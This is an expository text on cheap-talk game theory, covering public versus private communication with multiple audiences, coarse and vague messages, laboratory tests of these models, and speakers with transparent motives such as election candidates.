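There are two states. In the director's case, s1 is a year of strong profits and s2 a year of weak ones. She knows which it is, while her audiences know only that s1 has probability π. The first audience, Q, is the rating agency, which can give a high rating (q1) or a low one (q2). The second, R, is the union, which can ask for a large pay rise (r1) or a small one (r2). Each audience wants its action to match the state. A correct choice is worth x1 to the agency and y1 to the union in a strong year, and x2 and y2 in a weak one. A wrong choice is worth nothing. All four numbers are positive, so both audiences would always like to know the truth. Neither cares what the other does.

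The director's payoffs have the same form, except that they can be negative.

| | Agency acts correctly | Union acts correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Strong year (s1) | v1 | w1 |
| Weak year (s2) | v2 | w2 |

The speaker gets 0 from an audience whose action does not match the truth, so each entry is her gain or loss when that audience's action matches it. Her total payoff is the sum of her payoffs from the two audiences.

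Suppose she talks to the agency alone, and the agency believes her. Telling the truth gives her v1 in a strong year and v2 in a weak year, while lying gives her 0 in either. She is honest in both kinds of year only if neither v1 nor v2 is negative. If one of them is negative, she will lie in that kind of year, and an agency that understands this will ignore her. By the same reasoning, she can be honest with the union alone only if neither w1 nor w2 is negative.

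In public, one statement moves both audiences at once. The truth now pays v1 + w1 in a strong year and v2 + w2 in a weak one, and a lie still pays 0. Honest public talk is therefore possible when

v1 + w1 ≥ 0 and v2 + w2 ≥ 0.

The two conditions apply separately. A large gain from honesty in strong years can't make up for a small loss in weak ones, because she already knows which kind of year it is when she speaks.

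### Five cases

If all four payoffs are positive, the speaker is honest with anyone in any setting, which Farrell and Gibbons call full communication. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, gives the example of someone who invites two friends to an event and has no reason to mislead either of them about where it is. The sum of positive payoffs is also positive, so a speaker who would be honest with each audience separately will be honest with both together. This rules out mutual subversion, in which each audience would believe the speaker in private but neither would in public.

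In the opposite case, the speaker can't communicate credibly with either audience, in private or in public. A job applicant will say he is reliable whether he is or not, both in separate interviews and in a CV that every employer reads. Adding a second employer doesn't make his claim more credible to the first, because he wants to mislead both of them in the same direction.

Suppose an established firm is talking to its investors and to a rival that might enter its market. The firm gains 3 whenever its investors act on the truth about its position, strong or weak. It always wants the rival to think it is strong, so it gains 2 from the rival believing the truth if it is strong and loses 2 if it is weak. If the firm spoke to the rival privately, the rival would ignore it. In public, the firm gains 3 + 2 = 5 from honesty when it is strong and 3 − 2 = 1 when it is weak, so the rival can believe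 what it tells its investors. This is called one-sided discipline. If entry mattered twice as much, honesty when weak would give the firm 3 − 4 = −1. It would then claim to be strong regardless, and the investors would stop believing it too, which is called subversion.

Letters of recommendation are usually private, perhaps because the writer would be less frank if the candidate could read them. Farrell and Gibbons also mention summit meetings. If the negotiations were fully public, the leaders would speak to please voters at home and might tell each other nothing.

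The director's problem can produce the fifth case, mutual discipline. Suppose a high rating is worth 3 to her in a strong year, when she wants to borrow and expand, but only 1 in a weak year. Keeping the pay rise small is worth 3 in a weak year, when a large one might ruin the company, but only 1 in a strong year. Telling the truth gets her a high rating in a strong year and loses her one in a weak year, so v = (3, −1). With the union, the truth loses her a small pay rise in a strong year and gets her one in a weak year, so w = (−1, 3). Each pair contains a negative number, so neither audience would believe her in private. But if she speaks to both in public, the truth gains her 3 − 1 = 2 in a strong year and −1 + 3 = 2 in a weak one, so both can believe her.

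The director is credible in the first example because whether profits are strong or weak changes which audience matters more to her. Temptations to lie in opposite directions would not be enough. If a high rating were worth 2 every year and a small pay rise 1 every year, her net gain from honesty would be 2 − 1 = 1 in a strong year and −2 + 1 = −1 in a weak one. She would then say that profits were strong every year, and nobody would believe her.

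Farrell and Gibbons's other example of mutual discipline is a politician who talks to liberals and conservatives. He wants both groups' votes whatever his real views are, so neither group can believe him in private. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that he may be credible in public, where the image he wants to project may depend on the truth. For that to happen, a politician who is really a liberal must have a reason to care more about liberal votes than one who isn't. He might need those voters as allies in office, for example. A politician who values every vote equally whatever he believes has no such reason, and is closer to a speaker who wants approval in every state.

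### When silence pays better than the truth

The director gets 2 from public honesty in any year. Whether she could do better by revealing nothing depends on what her audiences do when they know nothing. An uninformed agency expects πx1 from giving a high rating and (1 − π)x2 from giving a low one, and chooses the larger. The union makes the same comparison with y1 and y2. The table shows the director's payoff from silence for each combination.

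| Uninformed agency gives | Uninformed union asks for | Silence pays in a strong year | Silence pays in a weak year |
|---|---|---|---|
| High rating | Small rise | 3 | 3 |
| High rating | Large rise | 2 | 0 |
| Low rating | Small rise | 0 | 2 |
| Low rating | Large rise | −1 | −1 |

The first row is the only one in which the speaker does better by staying silent than by being honest. In a strong year, the agency correctly gives her a high rating, which earns her 3, and the union's mistakenly small demand does not reduce her payoff. In a weak year, she gets 3 again, although now the union is right and the agency is mistaken. Silence therefore gets her the high rating and the small pay rise every year, without her having to give either audience the news that would hurt her.

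In general, when uninformed audiences choose (q1, r2), silence is better than honesty in s1 if w1 is negative and in s2 if v2 is negative. These are the same two temptations that made the director unbelievable in private. Under full communication neither exists, so silence is never better than honesty. Under one-sided discipline, at most one exists. The speaker may then wish, before she learns the state, she could commit to silence, but in one of the two states she would do at least as well by telling the truth.

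The agency and the union have the same information, but the agency acts as if profits were strong and the union acts as if they were weak, because they fear different mistakes. The agency chooses the high rating if π is above x2/(x1 + x2), and the union chooses the small demand if π is below y2/(y1 + y2). Suppose the agency loses twice as much by underrating a strong company as by overrating a weak one, and the union loses twice as much by asking too much of a weak company as by asking too little of a strong one. Then both conditions hold for any π between one-third and two-thirds. Farrell and Gibbons call a game incoherent when the audiences' uninformed actions suit different states, as here, and coherent when they suit the same one. Unlike Tolvanen's left-wing and right-wing voters, who disagreed about the odds because they had different evidence, the agency and the union can agree that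 the odds are even and still act in opposite ways.

The audiences do worse when the director stays silent. Suppose a correct choice is worth 2 to each audience in the state it worries about most and 1 in the other state. If the two states are equally likely, each audience gets 1.5 on average from an honest director and 1 from a silent one. An audience in this model always prefers to know the truth, though Farrell and Gibbons note that it might not if others reacted to its knowing.

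In their own example, a boss has two candidates for a promotion. Each candidate must now choose between staying with the firm and taking a job elsewhere, and would rather leave if she won't be promoted. If each thinks she has about an even chance, and would mind missing the promotion more than staying for nothing, both will stay. Once the boss names his choice, the other leaves. Similarly, a government that plans to build a highway through one of two neighbourhoods may want people in both to keep investing in their homes and businesses, and they might do so as long as they don't know the route.

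The highway resembles the choice of a capital in Aragones and Postlewaite's example, because people in each neighbourhood think an even chance of avoiding the highway is good enough to keep investing. But in their example people vote on a gamble, whereas here the government gains because people must decide whether to invest before they know the route.

The incoherent game is the model's clearest case for deliberate vagueness because the speaker could tell the truth and be believed. Everybody would believe the director with payoffs of 3 and −1, but she does better by telling them nothing. In the no-communication case, by contrast, nobody would believe the speaker if she told the truth. Under subversion, at least one audience would believe her in private, but the other audience's presence makes any public statement not credible.

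However, the case depends on both audiences giving her the benefit of the doubt. This is plausible for the boss and the highway, because the speaker wants people to carry on with what they are already doing. It is less plausible for the director. A cautious agency may well give a low rating to a company it knows nothing about, and a suspicious union may assume there is money to be had. She would then be in the last row of the table, where she loses 1 by staying silent in any year and still gains 2 by being honest.

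### Breaking the silence

Babbling is always an equilibrium here, as it was in Sally's job interview. Farrell and Gibbons use a test from Farrell (1993), *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games*, to explain why we should expect a speaker who would gain from telling the truth to tell it. The test assumes that speaker and audience share a language, so the audience can understand an unexpected statement and only has to decide whether to believe it.

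Suppose the uninformed agency would give a high rating and the uninformed union would ask for a large rise, as in the second row of the table. Everyone expects the director to say nothing of substance, which would give her 0 in a weak year. In such a year, she could instead say that profits are weak and explain that being believed raises her payoff from 0 to 2 if this is true, but would lower it from 2 to 0 if profits were strong. The audiences can check this argument even though they can't check the profits, so they should believe her, which gives her a reason to speak.

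An unexpected statement of this kind is a neologism. It is credible if the speaker would gain from being believed in exactly the states it describes. An equilibrium is neologism-proof if no credible neologism can disturb it. Farrell and Gibbons prove that in a coherent game with an honest equilibrium, the honest equilibrium is neologism-proof and the silent one, apart from exact ties, is not. They take this to mean that people will tell the truth in such a game whenever it would be believed.

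The argument fails in the first row of the table. The silent director already gets 3 in both kinds of year. She would get 2 if she surprised her audiences with the truth and 0 if she surprised them with a lie. She has no reason to make the speech, so the silence can last.

The same test can even rule out honesty. Suppose the audiences expect the director to report her profits truthfully, and she says, "I won't be discussing this year's figures." If they go back to their original beliefs, she gets 3 instead of 2. She gains this in both kinds of year, so her refusal carries no information, and they are right to go back to those beliefs. The refusal is therefore a credible neologism, and the test rules out honest reporting. Farrell and Gibbons point out this possibility in a footnote about a game with one audience and three actions, but about incoherent games they say only that the test may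 fail to rule out silence.

Lai and Lim (2018), in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games*, tested the idea in the laboratory. Participants played an honest equilibrium more often when it was neologism-proof, and the credibility of the available neologisms predicted how speakers departed from equilibrium. These results support the reasoning behind the neologism-proofness test, but the test is an incomplete guide because in some games no equilibrium passes it. McLean constructs such a game with two audiences and three states.

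### Public or private

If the speaker can choose the setting, everyone in a coherent game prefers the same one. Under mutual discipline they all want her to speak in public, and under subversion they all want her to tell the truth privately to the one audience that can believe her. In an incoherent game their preferences differ. The director's audiences want a public statement, but she may want to avoid making one. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that such a speaker might refuse to speak in public but be willing to talk to each audience in private, where nobody expects to learn anything. A politician who turns down a joint meeting with two opposed groups and then visits each of them may be doing this, although he may just want to avoid a confrontation.

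The model adds together the speaker's payoffs from the two audiences. *Persuading part of an audience* (Salcedo, 2019) instead studies a speaker who needs to win over only part of her audience. It finds that a candidate who needs only a majority can gain credibility through private messages, by telling some voters the truth and lying to others.

### Three states and mutual subversion

With more than two states, a speaker can reveal part of what she knows, for example by identifying one state but refusing to distinguish the other two. McLean shows that mutual subversion then becomes possible.

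In McLean's example, an organiser wants fewer children to be born outside marriage, and is looking for sponsors for one of three projects. The first is a campaign for laxer abortion laws, the second distributes information about family planning, and the third discourages sex before marriage. One sponsor strongly favours the first project, accepts the second and would try to sabotage the third. The other strongly favours the third, accepts the second and would try to sabotage the first. Say that help is worth 1 to the organiser and sabotage is worth −2.

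If he is planning the abortion campaign, he tells the first sponsor so when they are alone. Otherwise he stays vague. The sponsor then knows the project is one of the other two and, if family planning seems likely enough, offers help that is useful only for that. If the real project is the third, this help is useless, but nobody sabotages him. When he is alone with the second sponsor, he does the same, except that he names only the third project.

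In public, naming either the first or the third project would bring the organiser 1 in help and 2 in sabotage. He could try naming only the family-planning project, which both sponsors accept, but if he said anything else, they would know the project was one of the other two. McLean assumes that at least one sponsor would then prepare for the project it hates. To avoid this, the organiser would sometimes say "family planning" when it wasn't true. The sponsors would then stop believing him and learn nothing from his public statements, although each would have learned something in private.

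This is consistent with the two-state result. A speaker who would reveal everything to each audience in private will still reveal everything in public, however many states there are. The organiser, however, reveals only one state to each sponsor, and a different one to each. McLean proves that if a speaker would reveal the same state to both audiences in private, the speaker can also reveal it in public.

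A third state also makes the distinction between discipline and subversion less clear. In private, a speaker might tell one audience everything and the other nothing, but reveal part of the truth when speaking to both together. Speaking to both then leaves the first audience worse off and the second better off. McLean adds that a speaker with three possible states can sometimes benefit from choosing between private and public talk after learning the facts, even though the choice itself reveals some information.

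### The model in a laboratory

*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2010) tested the five cases on 48 Princeton students. In each round, a computer tossed a fair coin and showed the result to a speaker, who sent the message "heads" or "tails". A receiver who had seen only the message then chose one of two actions. Participants played 18 rounds in pairs and then 20 rounds in groups of three, in which both receivers saw the same message. Partners and roles changed at random every round, which made it hard to build a reputation. Each three-person game combined two of the two-person games, so the researchers could measure the effect of adding a second receiver.

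In the mutual-discipline game, for instance, the speaker lost 10 points after heads and gained 20 after tails if the first receiver acted on the truth. The figures were reversed for the second receiver, so telling both the truth in public gained her 10 points either way.

The table shows how often speakers told the truth and how often receivers believed them, by choosing the action that would be right if the message were true. The theory predicts 100% wherever an honest equilibrium exists. Elsewhere it predicts 50%, because the message should be unrelated to the coin and receivers should ignore it. The second column shows what the speaker gains in public when both receivers act on the truth.

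| Case | Public gain from truth (points) | Truth told: to receiver 1 alone / to receiver 2 alone / in public | Receiver 1 believed: alone / in public | Receiver 2 believed: alone / in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | +35 | 97% / 96% / 100% | 97% / 98% | 97% / 97% |
| One-sided discipline | +10 | 96% / 72% / 92% | 97% / 97% | 56% / 17% |
| Mutual discipline | +10 | 43% / 63% / 94% | 81% / 95% | 85% / 92% |
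| Subversion | −5 | 97% / 72% / 80% | 97% / 22% | 56% / 69% |
| No communication | −35 | 72% / 63% / 56% | 56% / 55% | 57% / 70% |

Speakers responded to the second audience as the theory predicts, most clearly under mutual discipline, where the same people told the truth about half the time in private and 94% of the time in public. The effect was weaker under subversion, where speakers should, in theory, have stopped being informative once the second receiver was listening but still told the truth in 80% of rounds.

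One reason may be that lying paid so little there. When the speaker gained from misleading her audience whatever the coin showed, truth-telling fell as the stakes rose, from 80% for 5 points to 72% for 15, 63% for 20 and 56% for 35. Five points were worth 20 cents, and some students may have been willing to give that up to avoid lying. Farrell and Rabin similarly took earlier experiments as a sign that some people tell the truth despite incentives to lie.

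It is harder to tell whether these were always the same people. Battaglini and Makarov class 38% of participants as truthful in public both when honesty benefited them and when it didn't. But a typical participant was the speaker in only two or three public rounds in which lying would have benefited them, so someone who lied occasionally could easily have been counted in this group.

The receivers did worse. Under one-sided discipline, speakers told the truth in 92% of rounds, but the second receiver believed them in only 17%. A receiver who ignored the message would have acted in line with it about half the time, so these receivers were mostly acting as if the opposite were true. They were wrong in at least three-quarters of the rounds, more often than if they had guessed at random.

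Battaglini and Makarov suggest that the second receiver looked only at his own conflict with the speaker and overlooked that the first receiver's presence gave her a reason to tell the truth. This would explain only some of the distrust, because receivers with the same payoffs believed the speaker 56% of the time when they were alone with her. It also doesn't fit the subversion game, in which the first receiver's interests matched the speaker's. If he had ignored the other receiver, he would have believed her nearly always, as he did in private, but he believed her only 22% of the time. Receivers evidently noticed that the other receiver's presence mattered, but often misjudged its effect.

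In private, by contrast, receivers were too trusting in the two games that make up mutual discipline. They believed speakers more than 80% of the time, though these speakers told the truth in only 43% and 63% of rounds. In these games, the speaker's and receiver's interests conflict when the coin lands on one side and agree when it lands on the other, and Battaglini and Makarov think this made the conflict harder to spot. Because trust was already high in private, public talk had little room to increase it. The second receiver believed the speaker 85% of the time in private and 92% in public, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

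Participants made fewer errors in the three-person games with practice. Receivers improved most when their own relationship with the speaker gave a misleading picture of the whole game. However, participants played 20 rounds and learned the true state after each one. A union that hears from a company once a year, and may never find out whether the director was honest, gets much less practice.

The experiment did not test the incoherent case. Speakers had to say "heads" or "tails", so they could not openly decline to answer. The receivers' payoffs also made both actions equally good for a receiver who knew nothing, so speakers could not expect silence to bring a favourable response and lacked the director's reason for staying quiet.

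Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues (2013), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences: An Experiment*, also found that speakers were more honest in public than in private, but the effect was "much weaker than predicted by the theory". They estimated that when talk was public, people thought fewer steps ahead about what others would do. Surprisingly, people thought further ahead when speaking privately to two receivers than to one.

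Farrell and Gibbons also assume that neither audience cares what the other does, which is often false of competitors. *Cheap talk with multiple strategically interacting audiences*, by Li and Peeters, reports an experiment in which an established firm had a reason to understate demand to two firms considering entering its market. The messages were more truthful than theory predicts, and the receivers inferred some of the truth from them. Yet entry decisions were no more efficient than they could have been without communication.

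## When is a public message coarse rather than clear or empty?

Farrell and Gibbons's director tells either the whole truth or nothing, because her profits can only be strong or weak, which rules out a partial answer such as "somewhere above average". Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, had already studied a speaker whose information can fall anywhere on a scale, but with only one listener. Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, add a second listener. Their model predicts when a public statement will be exact, when it will give only a range, and when it will convey no information.

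### One listener

Suppose a central banker has a private forecast of next year's inflation. A nurses' union is about to ask for a pay rise and thinks any inflation rate from 0 to 10% is equally likely. The banker wants pay to rise as fast as prices, while the union wants one percentage point more. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the rise it wants and the rise the union asks for.

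Like the mayor's figure for job losses, an exact forecast from the banker can't be credible, because the banker would understate it and the union would adjust for that.

Now suppose the union listens only for "below 7%" or "7% or more". If it hears "below 7%", its best guess is 3.5% and it asks for 4.5%. If it hears "7% or more", its best guess is 8.5% and it asks for 9.5%. A banker who expects 6% or 8% ends up 1.5 points from what she wants if she tells the truth and 3.5 points away if she lies. At exactly 7% she is indifferent, because both requests are 2.5 points away. She therefore has no reason to lie.

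A boundary at 5% would not work. The union would ask for either 3.5% or 8.5%, depending on the statement, and a banker who expected 5.5% would say "below 5%" because 3.5% is closer to what she wants. The boundary has to be high enough that a banker whose forecast is exactly at the boundary gains nothing from the lower statement.

To find it for any bias, put inflation on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for 10%. Call the union's bias b and the boundary c. "Below c" leads to a request of c/2 + b, and "above c" to one of (1 + c)/2 + b. A banker at the boundary is indifferent if c is halfway between the two:

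c = c/2 + 1/4 + b, so c = 1/2 + 2b.

With a bias of 0.1, the boundary is 0.7, as in the example. With a bias of 0.25, the boundary reaches 1, so no values are left for "above c" to cover. A union that wants pay to rise 2.5 points more than inflation therefore learns nothing, even though the union and the banker agree that pay should rise faster when prices do.

A smaller bias allows more messages. The same calculation for any two neighbouring ranges shows that each range is 4b shorter than the one below it. The table shows the most informative outcome for several biases. Its last column gives the union's expected loss as a share of its expected loss with no information.

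| The union wants inflation plus | Boundaries between messages | Union's remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | None needed: the forecast is exact | 0% |
| 0.2 points | 3.6%, 6.4%, 8.4%, 9.6% | 8% |
| 0.5 points | 5.3%, 8.7% | 19% |
| 1 point | 7% | 37% |
| 2 points | 9% | 73% |
| 2.5 points or more | No informative message | 100% |

The ranges are narrowest at the top because the banker is tempted to understate inflation. A high forecast goes against that temptation, so it can be fairly precise, while a low one has to be broad to be believable.

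Crawford and Sobel proved that talk takes this form under much more general assumptions. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the proof but confirmed the theorem. The example also has equilibria with fewer messages, including the one where the union ignores the banker. But before the forecast arrives, both sides prefer the most informative equilibrium, which gives them some reason to coordinate on it.

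The banker would also lose less on average if the union knew the exact forecast, but a range is the most precise statement she can credibly make. By contrast, the auditor in Matsuno (2026), *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma*, is not allowed to lie but does better by giving a range.

In Matsuno's model, an auditor knows the right value for a company's asset and will accept any figure within 1 of it. The manager wants to report the highest figure he can. If she tells him the value is 4, he reports 5. If she says only that it is between 3 and 5, his best choice is to report 4, because a higher figure risks rejection. She accepts either report, but on average she gets a figure closer to the true value by giving the range.

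### Two listeners

Now suppose the nurses want a rise five points above inflation. The banker also faces a shopkeepers' association, which will recommend a pay rise to its members and wants it three points below inflation. She still wants both rises to match inflation and cares equally about each. Each group cares only about its own decision. On the 0 to 1 scale, the biases are 0.5 and −0.3, both too large for the banker to tell either group anything in private.

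In public, both groups hear the same statement, so they make the same best guess, m. The shopkeepers choose m − 0.3 and the nurses m + 0.5. If the true forecast is s and the biases are b₁ and b₂, with average b̄, the banker's loss is

(m + b₁ − s)² + (m + b₂ − s)² = 2(m + b̄ − s)² + (b₁ − b₂)²/2.

The last term measures how far apart the groups are and does not depend on what she says. She therefore chooses her words as if she were speaking to a single listener with the average bias. Here the average is 0.1, the same as the bias of the union that wanted one extra point, so she can credibly say whether inflation will be above or below 7%.

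If the banker says "below 7%", the shopkeepers recommend 0.5% and the nurses ask for 8.5%. If she says "7% or more", the shopkeepers recommend 5.5% and the nurses ask for 13.5%. A banker who expects exactly 7% is indifferent, because either statement puts one group's figure 1.5 points from the 7% she wants and the other's 6.5 points away.

The table compares this case with three others. Goltsman and Pavlov use those in the second and fourth rows as their opening examples.

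| Biases | Average | What she can say in private | What she can say in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.4 | Nothing to either | Nothing |
| 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 | Everything to the unbiased group, nothing to the other | Nothing |
| −0.3 and 0.5 | 0.1 | Nothing to either | Whether the state is above or below 0.7 |
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | Nothing to either | The exact state |

In the second row, the unbiased group could be a pension fund that wants to raise pensions exactly in line with inflation. Farrell and Gibbons call this kind of case subversion.

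The bottom two rows are cases of mutual discipline. In the last row, an honest forecast leaves one group five points too high and the other five points too low, for a loss of 25 + 25 = 50. If she understates inflation by one point, the errors become four and six points, and her loss rises to 16 + 36 = 52. Overstating it by one point also gives a loss of 52. Any lie hurts her more with one group than it helps with the other, so she can be completely honest, however far apart the groups are.

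Disagreement between audiences therefore doesn't by itself make a speaker vague. The two groups in the last row disagree more than those in any other row, and they get the clearest statement. The speaker has to be vague, or say nothing of substance, when the audience's average preference differs from hers. If the groups move further apart while their average stays the same, she is worse off, but what she can say doesn't change.

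Whether a public message is clear, coarse or empty also depends on how much the speaker cares about each group. With quadratic losses, she responds to a weighted average of their biases. If the banker puts five-eighths of the weight on the shopkeepers and three-eighths on the nurses, the average is zero and she can announce the exact forecast. With equal weights, she can give only a range. If she puts three-quarters of the weight on the nurses, the average is 0.3 and she can convey nothing. Goltsman and Pavlov (2008), an earlier version of the paper, extends the weighted average to more than two listeners.

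The equal-weights result also applies when a speaker has one listener whose bias she doesn't know. If she thinks a stranger is equally likely to be a nurse or a shopkeeper, she should speak as she would to a nurse and a shopkeeper together.

### When the speaker prefers to talk in private

The banker prefers private talk when her listeners are extreme on average, because she may still be able to inform one of them. She prefers public talk when they are far apart but moderate on average. If she can tell each group something in private, she can also tell both something in public, since the average bias can't be further from zero than the larger of the two. (McLean's organiser, who could inform each sponsor in private but neither in public, has no counterpart here.)

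Between these cases, the choice can be close. Suppose the pension fund has no bias and the nurses want between 2.5 and 5 points more than inflation. In private, the banker can tell the fund everything and the nurses nothing. In public, she can tell both whether inflation will be high or low. Goltsman and Pavlov's formulas imply that she is better off in public if the nurses want less than about 2.9 extra points, and in private if they want more. The fund always prefers private messages because it hears the exact forecast, while the nurses always prefer a public statement because they learn nothing in private.

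When the banker can inform both groups in private, the better setting can switch back and forth between public and private as one group's bias changes, because a small change can add a message in one setting but not the other. If the biases point the same way and allow the same number of private messages, public talk is better. For example, biases of 0.1 and 0.2 each allow two messages in private, and their average allows two in public. The banker's messages lose usefulness at an increasing rate as the bias grows, so less is lost in total when both groups get messages based on the average bias than when one gets messages based on a smaller bias and the other on a larger one.

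### Combining the two

A speaker can sometimes do better by announcing part of what she knows and telling one group the rest in private. Suppose the pension fund is unbiased and the nurses want 2.5 extra points. The banker's expected loss, in squared percentage points, is 14.6 if she speaks only in private and 13.5 if she speaks only in public. Goltsman and Pavlov describe a combination that lowers it to 12.9. She publicly announces whether inflation will be above or below about 7.3%, and privately gives the fund the exact forecast only if it will be above.

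She stays silent even though she and the fund want the same thing. If she always told the fund everything, her announcement would matter only to the nurses, who are too biased to believe it. Leaving the fund uninformed gives her something to lose by saying "below 7.3%", which stops her from saying it when it is false.

The arrangement is fragile because, once she has said "below 7.3%", she and the fund would both gain if she privately told the fund more. If everyone expected her to do that, the nurses would have no reason to believe the announcement. Goltsman and Pavlov acknowledge that such an equilibrium may look unnatural. It is more plausible where private conversation isn't possible, as in their example of a firm that can meet its lender but not its many shareholders.

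In that example, the firm asks the lender to a private meeting only when business is very good or very bad, and tells it which. Shareholders see the meeting but don't know what the firm says. With a bias of 0.25 for both audiences, neither public nor private talk alone could inform them. Here, a firm with middling business might like the lender to think business is very bad. But it would have to call a meeting, and shareholders would then think business is probably very good, because the firm calls a meeting for the top 7% of states but only for the bottom 2%. Shareholders' unwanted reaction offsets the gain with the lender.

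### How errors can help

An unreliable messenger can also make communication possible. Suppose the banker faces only a union that wants 2.5 extra points and would normally learn nothing from her. She tells a mediator whether inflation will be above or below 8.3%. He passes on every report of "above" correctly but changes one in ten reports of "below" to "above".

When the union hears "above", it allows for a possible error, guesses 7.5% on average and asks for 10%. When it hears "below", it asks for 6.7%. A banker whose forecast is at the boundary, 8.3%, is equally far from both requests, so she will report honestly whichever side her forecast falls on. Without the errors, the union would ask for 11.7% after hearing "above", and a banker at the boundary would rather say "below". The errors weaken the union's response to the message she is reluctant to send. With them, the union's expected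 loss is a quarter lower than if it heard nothing.

The numbers come from Goltsman and Pavlov's best rule for a mediator. They show that for two listeners biased in the same direction by less than 0.5, a separate noisy channel to each works best. The banker can't produce the errors herself by tossing a coin, because she would follow the coin only if she were indifferent between the two responses, which happens at only one forecast. But a long enough conversation among the three parties can replace the mediator, with each listener helping to randomise what the other hears.

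Noise can also make a public statement more informative. With the pension fund and nurses who want five extra points, the average bias is again 0.25, so the same one-in-ten error would let the banker convey some information to both in public. She would still do better to speak to the fund alone.

### Words without sharp boundaries

"Below 7%" is coarse, but it clearly covers a forecast of 6.9%. Much ordinary language is vague instead. Lipman (2025), in *Why is Language Vague?*, calls a word precise if it picks out a definite set of things and vague if it doesn't. "Over six feet" is precise, though it leaves out the exact height. "Tall" is vague because no particular height separates tall people from the rest. Lipman asks why people use such words when they could agree on a cut-off, and says in his abstract that he doesn't know.

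His argument concerns a speaker and listener who want the same thing. Suppose the speaker sometimes calls a man of 5 foot 11 "tall" and sometimes "short". The result is an average of what would happen under two definite rules, one that always calls him tall and one that always calls him short. At least one of these rules must do as well as the average, so the pair could adopt it and lose nothing. The argument holds even if the language has very few words.

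In Lipman's example, someone has to collect a stranger, Mr X, at the airport and may approach only one person. She can see who is taller than whom but can't measure anyone. Her friend knows X's height and may describe him with one of two words. The best language uses one word if X is above the population's median height and the other if he is below it. She then approaches the tallest or the shortest person there, depending on the word. With two other people at the airport, she finds X 58% of the time. If heights are evenly spread, there is also an equilibrium in which the words mean roughly "middling" and "extreme". When she hears "extreme", she has to guess between the tallest and the shortest person, and overall she finds X only 43% of the time.

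The obvious defences of vagueness don't defeat the argument. If the speaker can't see exactly how tall someone is, the speaker and listener could agree on a precise word for each range of impressions. If "tall" has to mean one thing for a baby and another for a basketball player, they could agree on a cut-off for each. These cut-offs may be hard to remember, but Lipman replies that nobody has a model in which a vague meaning is easier to remember than a precise one.

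Lipman thinks vagueness is obviously useful, and he takes the result as a sign that standard models leave something out, perhaps that people's views of the world are themselves vague. In a postscript, he discusses work by Paul Égré and Benjamin Spector in which vague words help speakers convey their uncertainty. He points out that this works only if stating the probabilities directly is harder than using vague words. That seems a reasonable assumption for most conversations, but the standard model doesn't include it.

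In *Intentional Vagueness*, Blume and Board (2008) explain why people might use vague language when their interests differ. They assume that a listener may interpret any message a little differently than the speaker intended, and ask how speakers exploit this.

Suppose a teacher writes a reference for a student who is either strong or weak, and the reader initially thinks there is a 75% chance that the student is strong. The teacher chooses how warmly to praise the student, on a scale from 0 to 1. The reader perceives the praise with a random error with standard deviation 0.5, then estimates the probability that the student is strong. The teacher wants this estimate to be as high as possible if the student is strong, and 0.5 if the student is weak.

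In equilibrium, the letter writer gives a strong student the warmest praise, 1, and a weak student 0.26. Choosing 0 for the weak student would make the weakness plainer, but she deliberately writes a letter that the reader might mistake for a better one. She would want to write something warmer if he expected her to choose 0, and something cooler if he expected 0.52.

As with the mediator, unreliable interpretation can make communication possible. If the teacher wanted the reader's estimate for a weak student to be 0.6, perfectly understood letters could not work, because they would leave him certain, and she would rather he believed a weak student was strong than knew the truth. With errors, she can write a slightly cooler letter for a weak student and bring the estimate below the reader's initial 75%, which is too high even for her. Errors can also prevent communication. If only 10% of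 students were strong and she wanted an estimate of 0.3 for a weak one, she could be honest in a precise language but could convey nothing if the errors had a standard deviation of 1.

Blume and Board find that speakers are more intentionally vague when their interests conflict more with the listener's, at least in equilibria that survive small disturbances.

Lipman finds this use of vagueness intriguing but replies that it doesn't explain why friends also use vague words. The objection is fair if the question is why language is vague in general, but it matters less for a politician or central banker whose listeners want different things than she does. The harder problem in her case is that Blume and Board take the errors as given. Their model explains why a speaker would exploit a word that listeners interpret differently, but not why listeners who often hear her use it never learn what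 she means.

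## Can a speaker who wants only approval tell anyone anything?

The central banker and the teacher wanted their listeners to react to the facts, though not quite as the listeners would have chosen. A salesman on commission, by contrast, wants the customer to buy whether the product is good or bad. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2017) studies speakers like him, who want the same reaction whatever the truth is and whose listeners know it. Politicians who want to be elected and applicants who want to be hired are in much the same position. Listeners can learn something from such speakers in some cases but not in others.

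### When every candidate makes the same promise

Aragones and Postlewaite credit Harrington's *The Revelation of Information through the Electoral Process* (1992) with a pooling result, in which every candidate makes whichever promise wins. But Harrington's abstract describes an equilibrium in which candidates reveal what they intend to do.

Kartik and Van Weelden explain when campaign promises are informative in Harrington's model, where candidates don't know what the public wants. Candidates can all tell the truth in equilibrium if they would rather be in office when the public supports their favourite policy. If they care mainly about holding office, their promises are uninformative.

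Suppose a candidate favours high spending and wins only if she promises what voters turn out to want. She values office at 10 if voters also want high spending and at 8 if they don't, perhaps because an unpopular policy is harder to carry out. If voters are equally likely to want either, honestly promising high spending is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and falsely promising low spending is worth 0.5 × 8 = 4, so she is honest. If there is a 60% chance that they want low spending, honesty is worth 4 and lying 4.8, so she lies. But if losing would leave her with a job worth 7, honesty would be worth 8.2 and lying 7.6, so she would be honest again.

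This fits *The Revelation of Information through the Electoral Process*, in which promises are more likely to be informative when candidates have attractive opportunities outside office, when the office has little power, and when candidates' beliefs about the median voter are more uniform. The last condition presumably means that no promise seems clearly the most likely to win. A candidate who values office equally whatever the public wants makes whichever promise is more likely to be popular.

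Voters can also learn something if lying carries a penalty. *A Model of Electoral Competition with Incomplete Information* (Banks 1990) assumes that a winner who announced a false position suffers a penalty that rises with the distance between the announcement and the truth. Suppose winning is worth 10 to a candidate with extreme views. She has a 30% chance of winning if she admits them and a 50% chance if voters take her for a moderate. Her expected gain is 3 if she is honest and 0.5 × (10 − penalty) if she pretends to be a moderate, so she does better by pretending only if the penalty is below 4.

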